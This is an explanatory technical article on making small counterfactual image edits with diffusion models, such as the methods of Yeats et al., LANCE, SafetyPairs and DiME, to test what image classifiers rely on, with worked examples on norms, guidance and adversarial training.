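# Small counterfactual edits made with diffusion models as a test of what image classifiers rely on

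## What is a low-norm counterfactual image?

A counterfactual image is a photograph edited so that the object in it belongs to a different class, or so that an image classifier assigns it to one. For example, the edit might turn a cat into a dog in the same pose on the same sofa, or remove the smile from a face. The edit is "low-norm" when it is small by a pixel-by-pixel measure. Researchers use these images to study classifiers, which are programs that sort photographs into a fixed list of classes. They can make the edit without using the classifier and then check whether its output changes along with the object. Or they can use the classifier to guide the edit and then look at what had to change in the picture before the output changed. Since 2022 they have increasingly made the edits with diffusion models, the type of image generator used in systems such as Stable Diffusion.

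### Predictions and norms

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one number per class. In the standard set-up, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes, a final softmax function converts the network's raw scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The class with the largest value is the classifier's prediction, and that value is its confidence. For example, a classifier that gives "cat" 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and all other classes a total of 0.1 predicts "cat" with confidence 0.7. People treat these values as probabilities, but the softmax function doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7.

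The image is also a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the original image from the edited one gives 3,072 differences, and a norm combines them into a single number that measures the size of the edit. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the straight-line distance between the two images. L0 is the number of values that changed, and L-infinity is the largest single change. Three invented edits to a CIFAR-10 image show how much the norms can differ.

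| Edit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 values change by 0.1 each | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One value changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3,072 values change by about 0.018 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 | 0.018 |

An edit with an L2 norm of 1 could be a faint patch, a single coloured speck, or a thin grain over the whole picture. Its norm does not measure whether a viewer would now see a different object.

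Published figures are not always comparable, because conventions differ. Carlini and Wagner calculate L0 by counting changed pixels rather than changed values, so 100 changed values may be as few as 34 pixels. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (Yeats, Darwin and colleagues, 2024) ignores differences below 0.02 and divides the count by the size of the image, which would give the 100-value edit an L0 of about 0.03 and the all-over grain an L0 of zero. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) uses the mean squared difference where others use L2, which gives about 0.0003 for each of the three edits.

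### Adversarial examples, class-changing edits and prediction-flipping edits

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier misclassifies it even though its true class has not changed. A class-changing edit is a small edit that changes the image's true class, regardless of what any classifier predicts. A prediction-flipping edit is a small edit that changes the class that the classifier under study predicts, whether or not the true class changes.

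The literature uses "counterfactual" for both class-changing and prediction-flipping edits, which causes much confusion. Yeats and colleagues mean a class-changing edit, which shows how the picture would look if its true class were different. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, mean a prediction-flipping edit. They require the classifier to assign the target class high probability and the image to look natural, while staying as close to the original as those two conditions allow.

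Suppose the classifier labelled the original photograph correctly. An edit then has four possible outcomes.

| | The prediction stays the same | The prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The true class stays the same** | The classifier is stable against a change that should not matter. | The classifier errs. If the change is invisible, this is the usual adversarial example and shows fragility. If it is visible, such as a new background, it suggests reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the class in the training data without defining it. |
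| **The true class changes** | The classifier has missed a real change of class. This failure is excessive invariance. | The edit is both class-changing and prediction-flipping. The classifier responded, though perhaps to something else that the edit altered, and its new answer may still be wrong. |

Accuracy on ordinary test photographs does not show whether a classifier handles small changes correctly, because the test never pairs an image with a nearly identical image from another class. Adversarial examples test only small changes that leave the true class the same. A classifier that ignored every small change would pass those tests but fail on every edit that changes the class.

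Not every image fits the table. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that some images have no true class, because they are unrealistic or because expert viewers disagree about them. For example, a half-finished blend of cat and dog belongs in neither row. The classifier may also have been wrong about the original image, in which case flipping its prediction can correct the error. In their tests on face photographs in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) include such misclassified images and edit them until the classifier labels them correctly.

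### Why one search finds both counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The usual way to find a prediction-flipping edit is to minimise a sum of two terms. Freiesleben writes it as

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{des})$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the candidate, $f$ the classifier and $y_{des}$ the prediction that the searcher wants. The term $d(x, x')$ grows with the size of the edit. The other term grows with the gap between the classifier's output and the desired one, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that gap carries. Many attacks that produce adversarial examples minimise the same sum. The true class of $x'$ appears nowhere in it, so the search has no means of preferring a real change of class to a trick.

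Freiesleben gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. A search on that model might find that a rejected applicant would have succeeded with a salary 5,000 euros higher and one fewer loan. It might also find that she would have succeeded by declaring two more pets than she has. Both are small changes that flip the decision, but the first is useful advice and the second is a way to cheat.

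Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are therefore the same thing. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced counterfactual explanations of automated decisions in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent, but say they differ in meaning, because a person can make sense of a change in salary but not of a change in 900 separate pixel values. Freiesleben responds with a thought experiment about a classifier that is never wrong. Editing a handwritten 3 until it becomes a 9 still changes the prediction, so this classifier has counterfactuals, but it has no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A lesser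 difference is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different prediction, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

The thought experiment shows that the concepts differ, but it gives little help to someone searching with a real classifier, which has errors for the search to find. Freiesleben explains that the search finds these errors easily because training photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and photographs of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest image with a different prediction is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output is unreliable for such images. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better measure of distance would solve this problem.

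Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how close the methods are. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and whose prediction flips where the score crosses zero. The shortest route to a target score $s$ runs at right angles to that boundary, along $w$:

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

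Wachter's counterfactual method makes this edit when it reaches its target exactly. DeepFool, a standard attack, makes the edit $-f(x)\,w / \lVert w \rVert^2$, which is the same edit when the target score is zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack also makes this edit under a suitable setting. A neural network is not a weighted sum, so for a network the three methods agree only to the extent that a linear approximation near $x$ is accurate.

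Their experiments used tables of personal data on income, bail and credit, not images. For each person, they ranked the features by how much a counterfactual method changed them, ranked them again by how much an attack changed them, and compared the two rankings. On the bail data, with a neural network, the rank correlation between Wachter's method and DeepFool was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. They also compared a counterfactual method and an attack that both search inside a generative model so that they return only realistic inputs. Given the same generator, the two minimise the same objective, and their rank correlation was 0.90 or above. Restricting a search to realistic inputs therefore does not by itself turn an attack into an explanation, which matters for the later methods built on diffusion models.

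### Adversarial training

The main defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that is high when the classifier does badly. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most within a norm budget $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the program moves each image in a batch several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, brings it back within the budget if it goes over, and then updates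 the weights on the altered images. A classifier trained this way is called a robust classifier, and one trained without the attack is called a standard classifier.

Mądry and colleagues measured the budget in L-infinity and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Yeats and colleagues measured it in L2. Under an attack with a budget of 0.5, their standard classifier got 5.75% of CIFAR-10 test images right, while a robust classifier trained with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ got 54.73%. The robust classifier was less accurate on untouched test images, scoring 84.87% against 93.08% for the standard one.

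The formula keeps the label $y$ fixed for every $\delta$ within the budget, which assumes that no such change turns the object into something else. If an edit within the budget does change the object's class, adversarial training rewards the classifier for giving the edited image the wrong label.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later work follows. Fix a scale of noise levels $t$ (they used 1,000) and define a noisy version of an image $x_0$ at each level as

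$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, one independent draw per value. As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards 0 and $\sigma_t$ grows, until at the top of the scale almost nothing but noise remains. For each training step the program picks an image and a noise level at random, mixes in fresh noise, and shows the mixture to a neural network, which must predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

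The network learns to predict the average noise given the mixture, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. It cannot recover the exact noise because many different pairs of image and noise add up to the same mixture. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. It repeats these steps at lower and lower noise levels until a clean picture remains.

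The predicted noise is also, up to a factor, the score: the gradient of the log probability density, which points towards more probable images. The relation is

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t) \approx -\sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

The sign is negative because adding noise moved the image away from realistic ones, so the opposite direction leads back. According to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026), predicting noise and predicting the score are largely the same regression problem with different weights on the noise levels. Scores are useful for counterfactuals because they can be added. To get an image that is probable, belongs to a certain class, and is near a given photograph, one can write each requirement as a probability density and multiply the densities, which means adding their scores during denoising.

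The process need not start from pure noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) starts with an existing picture, such as a rough painting in coloured strokes, adds noise up to an intermediate level, and denoises from there. The noise wipes out fine detail but leaves the broad layout, and the model then fills in realistic detail. More noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the input, until at full noise the output is unrelated to it. For stroke paintings, Meng, He and colleagues found that starting 30% to 60% of the way through the noising process worked well. Counterfactual methods adopted this approach. Augustin and colleagues start halfway up a scale of 200 steps, and Jeanneret and colleagues start at step 60 of 200.

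### Guidance with and without a classifier

Denoising alone yields a realistic image of no particular class. Guidance is the extra term that pushes it towards a chosen one. By Bayes' rule, the score for images of class $y$ is the plain score plus the gradient of a classifier's log probability for $y$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t)$$

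In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) built classifier guidance on this identity. At every denoising step, they shift the image along the classifier's gradient, multiplied by a weight. A larger weight gives clearer examples of the class but less variety. Because the classifier has to judge partly denoised images, they trained one on noisy images, and an ordinary classifier can't be substituted directly.

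In a simple one-dimensional case, *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) shows that larger guidance weights bend the denoising path away from the classifier's decision boundary. The smallest edit produces an image just across that boundary, so strong guidance makes it harder to keep the norm small.

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out that following a classifier's gradient is also a way to attack a classifier, so the apparent gain in image quality might come partly from fooling the networks that measure quality. Dhariwal and Nichol had reported that they could raise the guidance weight tenfold without producing adversarial examples, but their classifier was trained on noisy images. Augustin and colleagues could not avoid adversarial examples with a standard classifier, whose guidance produced hardly any visible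 change. Much of the later work tries to keep the edit from becoming adversarial noise.

Ho and Salimans' alternative does without the classifier. They train one diffusion network that receives the class label as an extra input, and drop the label at random for some of the training images, so that the network can predict noise both with and without it. During generation they combine the two predictions:

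$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

The difference between the two predictions indicates what makes an image more typical of class $y$ than of images in general, and the weight $w$ amplifies this difference. If both predictions were exact, their combination would equal guidance by a classifier derived from the diffusion model itself through Bayes' rule. Real networks make inexact predictions, so the combination need not be the gradient of any classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that classifier-free guidance gives markedly better images in practice, and lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted it.

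Classifier-free guidance has an advantage for class-changing edits: it makes the image without using the classifier that will later be tested on it. A prediction-flipping edit needs that classifier's output, usually its gradient, and so carries the risk that Ho and Salimans describe.

### Counterfactuals before diffusion models

Earlier methods used autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and rebuild it, or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Both generate an image from a code, so changing the code changes the image. Augustin and colleagues found these methods hard to scale: some handled only datasets with few classes, one needed a new GAN for every classifier, and others returned realistic images that had little in common with the original. Jeanneret and colleagues, who believed theirs to be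 the first counterfactuals from a diffusion model, said they switched because diffusion models train more stably, cover a wider range of real images, and offer noise levels that control coarse and fine detail separately. They compared methods on adding or removing a smile in face photographs, using FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Their method scored 3.17, against 29.4 for the best earlier one, DiVE, which used an autoencoder. Part of such a gap can come from changing the photograph less, since an unedited photograph is already realistic.

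## How can a diffusion model make one without consulting a classifier?

In April 2024, Yeats and colleagues published a way to make class-changing edits with a diffusion model alone. The model learned the classes from labelled photographs, and classifier-free guidance pushes each image towards the target class. An extra term in the denoising keeps the image close to the original photograph. The researchers use the classifier they want to test only after the edits are finished.

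Because the edits don't depend on a classifier, the same ones can be used to test any number of classifiers. The experiments used six on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training budgets from 0 to 2, and four on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers whose classes are the ten digits. If each classifier had guided its own edits, each would have been tested on different images, and a gap between two scores might have come from the images rather than the classifiers. A search guided by the classifier is also a poor way to find excessive invariance, because it keeps altering the image until the prediction changes.

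### Multiplying two distributions

Yeats and colleagues multiply two probability distributions, one for realistic images of the target class and one for images near the original. If $\mu$ is the original image, $x'$ a candidate edit and $y'$ the target class, the product is

$$q(x') \propto p(x' \mid y')\; n(x' \mid \mu)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first factor, which is high for realistic images of class $y'$. The second factor is the neighbourhood distribution. It peaks at the original image and falls off with distance, at a rate that the researchers set through a scale $r$. A candidate is probable under $q$ only if both factors are reasonably high. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the two scores add:

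$$\nabla \log q(x') = \nabla \log p(x' \mid y') + \nabla \log n(x' \mid \mu)$$

Denoising needs a score at every noise level, not only for clean images. The diffusion network estimates the first score at each level. The second needs no network, because the neighbourhood is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $r$ for each pixel value. Noising multiplies everything by $\alpha_t$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, so the noised neighbourhood is also Gaussian, with mean $\alpha_t \mu$ and variance $\alpha_t^2 r^2 + \sigma_t^2$. Its score is

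$$\nabla \log n_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t \mu - x_t}{\alpha_t^2 r^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

This is a pull towards the (shrunken) original that grows in proportion to the distance from it. The network's output is predicted noise, which equals $-\sigma_t$ times the score, so the pull has to go through the same conversion before joining the guided prediction $\tilde\epsilon$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \tilde\epsilon(x_t, y') - \sigma_t\, \frac{\alpha_t \mu - x_t}{\alpha_t^2 r^2 + \sigma_t^2}$$

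Yeats and colleagues' printed formula lacks the factor $\sigma_t$ in front of the fraction. This looks like a mistake, since their formula for guidance includes it. Without it, the pull towards the original would be too strong by a factor of $1/\sigma_t$, which is 10 at $\sigma_t = 0.1$ and 100 at $\sigma_t = 0.01$. Their appendix correctly describes the sampling as adding one score to the other, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

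Sampling starts from pure noise, unlike in SDEdit, and runs as usual with the adjusted prediction. The original image therefore affects the result only through the pull.

Adding the scores is exact only for clean images. The ordinary sampler needs the score of the distribution you get by multiplying the two distributions and then adding noise, but the sum of the two noised scores corresponds to adding noise before multiplying. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, showed that the two orders give different distributions, so the ordinary sampler draws incorrect samples from a product. *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC* (2024) points out that the distributions differ even for Gaussians.

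An example with a single pixel value shows the size of the error. Suppose the value's distribution in the target class has mean 0 and variance 1, and the neighbourhood has mean 1 and variance 0.04. Halfway through the noising, where $\alpha_t^2 = \sigma_t^2 = 0.5$, the noised product has mean 0.68 and variance 0.52, but the summed scores correspond to a distribution with mean 0.47 and variance 0.34.

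Du and colleagues correct for this by taking several small random steps along the summed score at each noise level before moving to the next. *CMAD* (2026), which combines several diffusion models, steers them by optimal control instead of sampling from the product. Yeats and colleagues report only the ordinary sampler, so their edits are not exact draws from $q$. This would be a serious fault in a statistical estimate, but it matters less for testing a classifier, because an edit only has to show the target class and stay close to the original, and people can check both in the finished image.

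### Gaussian and Laplace neighbourhoods

Yeats and colleagues tried a second neighbourhood, which they call "Boltzmann-inspired". Statisticians know it as the Laplace distribution. For each pixel value its density is

$$n(x' \mid \mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\, r} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}\,|x' - \mu|}{r}\right)$$

The Laplace neighbourhood has the same standard deviation $r$ as the Gaussian but a sharp peak at the original value. On a clean image, its score always points back to the original and has constant size $\sqrt{2}/r$, so the pull is equally strong for small and large changes. The Gaussian's pull is weak for small changes and grows as they get larger.

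To see how this affects an edit, take one pixel value, ignore the noise, and set $r = 0.2$. Suppose the target class pulls the value towards a point $d$ above the original, with a force of 25 times the remaining gap. The Gaussian neighbourhood pulls back with a force of $1/r^2 = 25$ times the change made so far. The two forces balance halfway, so the value changes by $d/2$ however small $d$ is. The Laplace neighbourhood pulls back with a constant force of 7.07. The class's initial pull is $25d$, so the value moves only if $d$ is more than 0.283, and it then changes by $d - 0.283$.

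We can apply this to 100 pixel values, where the change towards the target class would be 0.1 in 99 of them and 0.8 in the last.

| | Gaussian neighbourhood | Laplace neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each of the 99 values | 0.05 | 0 |
| Change in the last value | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| L0 of the edit | 100 | 1 |
| L1 of the edit | 5.35 | 0.52 |
| L2 of the edit | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The most probable edit under a Gaussian neighbourhood makes small changes to all the values, while under a Laplace neighbourhood it puts the whole change where that most increases the probability of the class. The sampler draws random values instead of the most probable ones, so in real edits with a Laplace neighbourhood most pixels still change very slightly.

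Noise also rounds off the sharp peak. The exact score of a noised Laplace distribution is a ratio of exponentials multiplied by tail areas of the bell curve, and computing it directly is numerically unstable. Yeats and colleagues noticed that its graph is S-shaped: the pull grows with distance near the original and levels off further out. They therefore replaced it with hardtanh, a function that returns its input between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that range:

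$$\nabla \log n_t(x_t) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\alpha_t r}\, \mathrm{hardtanh}\big(\gamma_t\,(x_t - \alpha_t \mu)\big)$$

The factor in front is the height at which the pull levels off. The number $\gamma_t$ gives the approximation the same slope as the exact score at the original value:

$$\gamma_t = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\alpha_t r} - \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma_t \sqrt{\pi}} \cdot \frac{1}{e^{u^2}\, \mathrm{erfc}(u)}, \qquad u = \frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t r}$$

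Here erfc is the complementary error function, which measures those tail areas. $\gamma_t$ is always negative, so the pull is toward the original. This score must also be multiplied by $-\sigma_t$ before it is added to the noise prediction, and the printed formula omits $\sigma_t$ here too.

With $r = 0.2$ and $\sigma_t = 0.1$, the approximate pull is proportional to distance for differences up to about 0.17 and constant beyond that. At $\sigma_t = 0.01$, it is proportional only up to about 0.013. So for most of the denoising, the Laplace neighbourhood acts on small differences much like a Gaussian, and it suppresses them strongly only in the last steps, when the noise is almost gone.

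### Making and checking the edits

For the main experiments, Yeats and colleagues used the Laplace neighbourhood with a scale of 0.2, a guidance weight of 15 and 1,000 sampling steps. They made two edits per class for each of 10,000 training images, giving 200,000 edits each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The ten classes include the image's own, so 20,000 edits in each set keep the original class. These serve as a control, because if a classifier fails on them too, the cause may be how the generator altered the image rather than the change of class.

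A guidance weight of 15 is high. Under the formula for classifier-free guidance, it multiplies the probability of an image by the 16th power of the probability of the class given that image. The first factor of the product therefore strongly favours unmistakable examples of the target class, and the neighbourhood has to counteract a strong pull towards them. The method is also slow. Guidance needs two noise predictions per step, so a single edit takes 2,000 runs of the network, and the edits for one dataset take 400 million.

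The quality of the edits was measured by how often standard classifiers predicted the intended class. On CIFAR-10 they did so with high accuracy, while robust classifiers often predicted the original class. A standard classifier's agreement is only indirect evidence that the true class has changed, since adversarial noise can also produce it. But noise designed to fool a classifier is usually made by following that classifier's gradient, and these edits were made without doing so.

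They also compared the sizes of edits made in three ways, using at least 1,000 training images for each experiment. The Laplace edits had lower L2 and L0 than the Gaussian ones. The third set was made with a robust classifier. The program started from the photograph and took steps of 0.05 along the classifier's gradient for the target class, stopping when the classifier's confidence reached 0.9 or after 200 steps. The Laplace edits were no larger in L2 than this third set, even though they were made without guidance from a classifier. This result depends partly on the stopping rule, because a threshold below 0.9 would have ended the robust classifier's search sooner and left smaller edits.

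On SVHN, the standard classifier recognised the intended digit considerably less often in the diffusion model's edits than in the robust classifier's. Yeats and colleagues suggest two causes, and found examples of both when they looked at the images. First, the robust classifier used for SVHN was trained with a budget of only 0.4, so it may have made some adversarial changes that also fooled the standard classifier, making its edits seem more successful than they were. Second, diffusion models tend to ignore the class label when images are as simple as house numbers, and then merely remove noise. An edit labelled "7" may then still show a 1, for example. A classifier that outputs "1" for this image is correct, but the experiment counts it as an error, so the SVHN results are likely to overstate excessive invariance.

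The distances between images and their edits also contain information about class. An image of a cat should need little change to become a typical cat and more change to become a truck. Yeats and colleagues used this to build a classifier that edits an image towards every class and picks the class whose edits are closest to the original on average. It was right for about 85% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 93% for their standard classifier. It also needs thousands of network runs per image, so it has no practical use as a classifier. The result does support the editing method, because the classifier can only do this well if edits towards the true class are usually smaller than edits towards the other nine.

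All this comes from one kind of diffusion model and two collections of tiny images. Yeats's dissertation, *Advancing Regularization Methods for Interpretable and Robust Deep Learning* (2024), extended the study to STL10, a set of larger object photographs, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

### Edits from written instructions

The method of Yeats and colleagues needs a diffusion model trained on the same classes as the classifier. General image editors, which follow instructions such as "replace the grass with snow", do not have this requirement. Researchers can use them on ordinary photographs and describe what to change, including features that can change without changing the true class.

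Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) built *LANCE*, an early system of this kind, to stress-test classifiers. One program writes a caption for the photograph. A language model then changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the medium (from a photograph to a painting, say). A filter discards changes that alter the class name. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph. It works backwards from the photograph to noise that would regenerate it, then denoises with the new caption, reusing parts of its internal state from the original to preserve the layout. These edits should preserve the true class, so any change in the prediction counts against the classifier. The procedure doesn't limit the size of the pixel change, and a new background can change most of the picture.

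Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose classes where earlier work had found that classifiers rely heavily on context. As a control, they also passed each photograph through the generator without changing the caption. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Model | Original | Regenerated, caption unchanged | Edited |
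|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 79.00 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42 | 85.24 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 48.27 |

The control shows that regenerating a photograph barely affects accuracy, so the drops of 4 to 8 points come from the edits. Some of each drop may occur because an edit made the original label wrong, not because the classifier made a mistake. Fifteen people judged that the original label still fitted 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. The remaining 5% could account for a drop of up to 5 points. In one such case, the editor replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". Individual cases in which the label clearly still holds are therefore stronger evidence than the average drop. For example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same scene with schnauzers.

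Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, used a newer editor, FLUX Kontext, to change photographs from the class "unsafe" to the class "safe" under a written content policy. They had GPT-4o write a short instruction to remove whatever broke the policy, such as a weapon or an insulting gesture. They edited only in this direction because an unsafe image usually has one offending feature, while a safe image could become unsafe in many ways.

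After each edit, GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions about the new image, some on what should have changed and others on what should have stayed the same. One edit, for instance, failed this check because the editor had needlessly altered a flag. The check rejected 72% of all attempts. Helbling and colleagues then looked at the remaining images themselves and rejected 23% of them, so the automatic check alone would have let through a sizeable share of bad edits. Only about 22% of the text-guided edits survived both checks.

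Eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, were tested on the resulting 1,510 pairs of images. Each model received the policy and had to say whether an image broke it. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 73%, and every model scored 0.2 to 5 points lower than on the ordinary photographs in the source collection. The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. A model that did this had missed the unsafe content in the original, so the pair is little evidence of how it responds to the edit. The next most common error was to call both unsafe, which is excessive invariance.

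Both studies tested a model that they had also used to prepare the edited images. Helbling and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the editing instructions and screen the edits, and it was also one of the eight models they tested. Prabhu and colleagues used CLIP to select edited images and then tested CLIP. The screening could have favoured images that these two models get right or images that they get wrong, so their scores are harder to interpret than those of the other models.

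A classifier can also influence edits through training. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to change a CIFAR-10 image directly from one class to another. Once trained, the network edits images without calling the classifier. Training, however, sorts the images by the classifier's predictions rather than their true labels, and penalises the network when the classifier does not assign the target class to an edited image. The edits are therefore fitted to that classifier, and a different classifier would need a newly trained network.

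Text-guided editors have improved since LANCE, but researchers still check for unwanted changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests vision-language models with edits from FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. A detection program outlines the object named in the instruction, and the test accepts an edit only if enough has changed inside the outline and little outside it. Colour, edges and local structure all count towards the measured change. This check catches an altered flag in the background, but it doesn't verify that the change inside the outline is the right one.

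Undetected bad edits do more damage in training than in testing. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed a simple linear classifier trained on edits meant to preserve the label, some of which had changed the class. Suppose the object indicates the correct label 99% of the time, and a spurious cue that the edits leave unchanged does so 95% of the time. By Alavi's formula, the classifier still correctly labels images with a misleading cue as long as fewer than about 4% of the accepted edits are bad. If the training data contain no exceptions to the cue and the classifier fits them perfectly, a single bad edit can make it ignore the object. In a simulation with 1,000 training points, one bad edit reduced accuracy on images with a misleading cue to zero.

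## How can the classifier under study steer the edit?

Most methods for making prediction-flipping edits use the classifier's gradient, which measures how fast the target class's score would rise with an increase in each pixel value. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance requires a classifier trained on noisy images, but the classifiers people want to explain have usually been trained only on clean photographs, so their gradients on half-denoised images are unreliable. Training a new classifier on noisy images would not solve the problem, because the edits would then explain the new classifier instead of the original one.

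The usual solution is to construct a clean image at every denoising step, compute the classifier's gradient on that image, and apply the gradient to the noisy image. How theClean image is constructed largely determines how slowly the method runs and how reliable its gradients are.

### DiME: a full denoising at every step

Jeanneret and colleagues called their 2022 method DiME. They trained a diffusion model on CelebA faces without using any labels, so only the classifier supplies information about the target class. In their main experiments, the classifier predicted whether a person was smiling, or whether the person was young. The program makes an edit as follows:

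1. It adds noise to the original photograph $x$ up to level 60 of 200.
2. It computes a loss on the current clean image $\hat{x}_t$, and the gradient of that loss. In the first round, the clean image is the original photograph.
3. It rescales the gradient and uses it to shift the next denoising step, which lowers the noise by one level.
4. From the new noisy image, it runs ordinary denoising without guidance down to level 0. The result is the clean image for the next round. The program uses it only to compute the gradient, and then returns to the noisy image.
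5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the classifier still does not predict the target class, the program starts again with a larger weight on the classifier.

The loss has two main terms:

$$L = \lambda_c\, L_{class}(\hat{x}_t) + \lambda_p\, L_{perc}(\hat{x}_t, x)$$

The first loss term is the target class's raw score with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises the score. The second is a perceptual loss, which uses another trained network to compare the clean image with the original and grows as their content diverges. The perceptual loss has a weight $\lambda_p$ of 30. The first term's weight, $\lambda_c$, starts at 8 and rises to 10, then 15, if the edit keeps failing. A small L1 term also pulls the noisy image towards the original.

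The rescaling in step 3 is a shortcut. The clean image depends on the noisy one through as many as 59 runs of the diffusion network, and the exact gradient would have to pass back through all of them, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead rearrange the noising formula $x_t = \alpha_t \hat{x}_t + \sigma_t \epsilon$ and treat the noise $\epsilon$ as fixed:

$$\hat{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon}{\alpha_t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla_{x_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\, \nabla_{\hat{x}_t} L$$

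In their paper, the factor is $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, because their $\alpha_t$ is the square of the one used here. The formula assumes that changing one value in the noisy image changes only the corresponding value in the clean image. A real denoiser may spread the change over neighbouring pixels or remove it as noise.

The gradient is also random, because denoising adds fresh noise and would produce a different clean image each time. Averaging over several clean images would give a steadier gradient, but Jeanneret and colleagues use one per step to save time and rely on the errors averaging out over the 60 steps. They found that the probability of the target class in successive clean images rose on average but fluctuated until about level 20. One benefit of the randomness is that repeated runs on the same photograph give visibly different edits.

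DiME's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. In a single attempt, the 60 guided steps each run the diffusion network once, and the full denoisings add 59 + 58 + … + 1 = 1,770 runs. The total of 1,830 matches the figure of about 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report. With $\lambda_c$ fixed at 8, the method flipped 80.1% of predictions, so about a fifth of the images needed at least a second attempt.

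Starting with a weight of 15 could have avoided most of these repeats, since it flipped 97.7% by itself, but the images were less realistic. Jeanneret and colleagues explain that too strong a gradient adds noise that the diffusion model can't recognise and remove, and that the resulting artefacts may happen to affect the classifier. Raising the starting noise level from 60 to 70 involves a similar compromise. It increased the flip rate from 97.9% to 99.7%, but it made the edits about 11% larger in L1 and would take 2,485 network runs.

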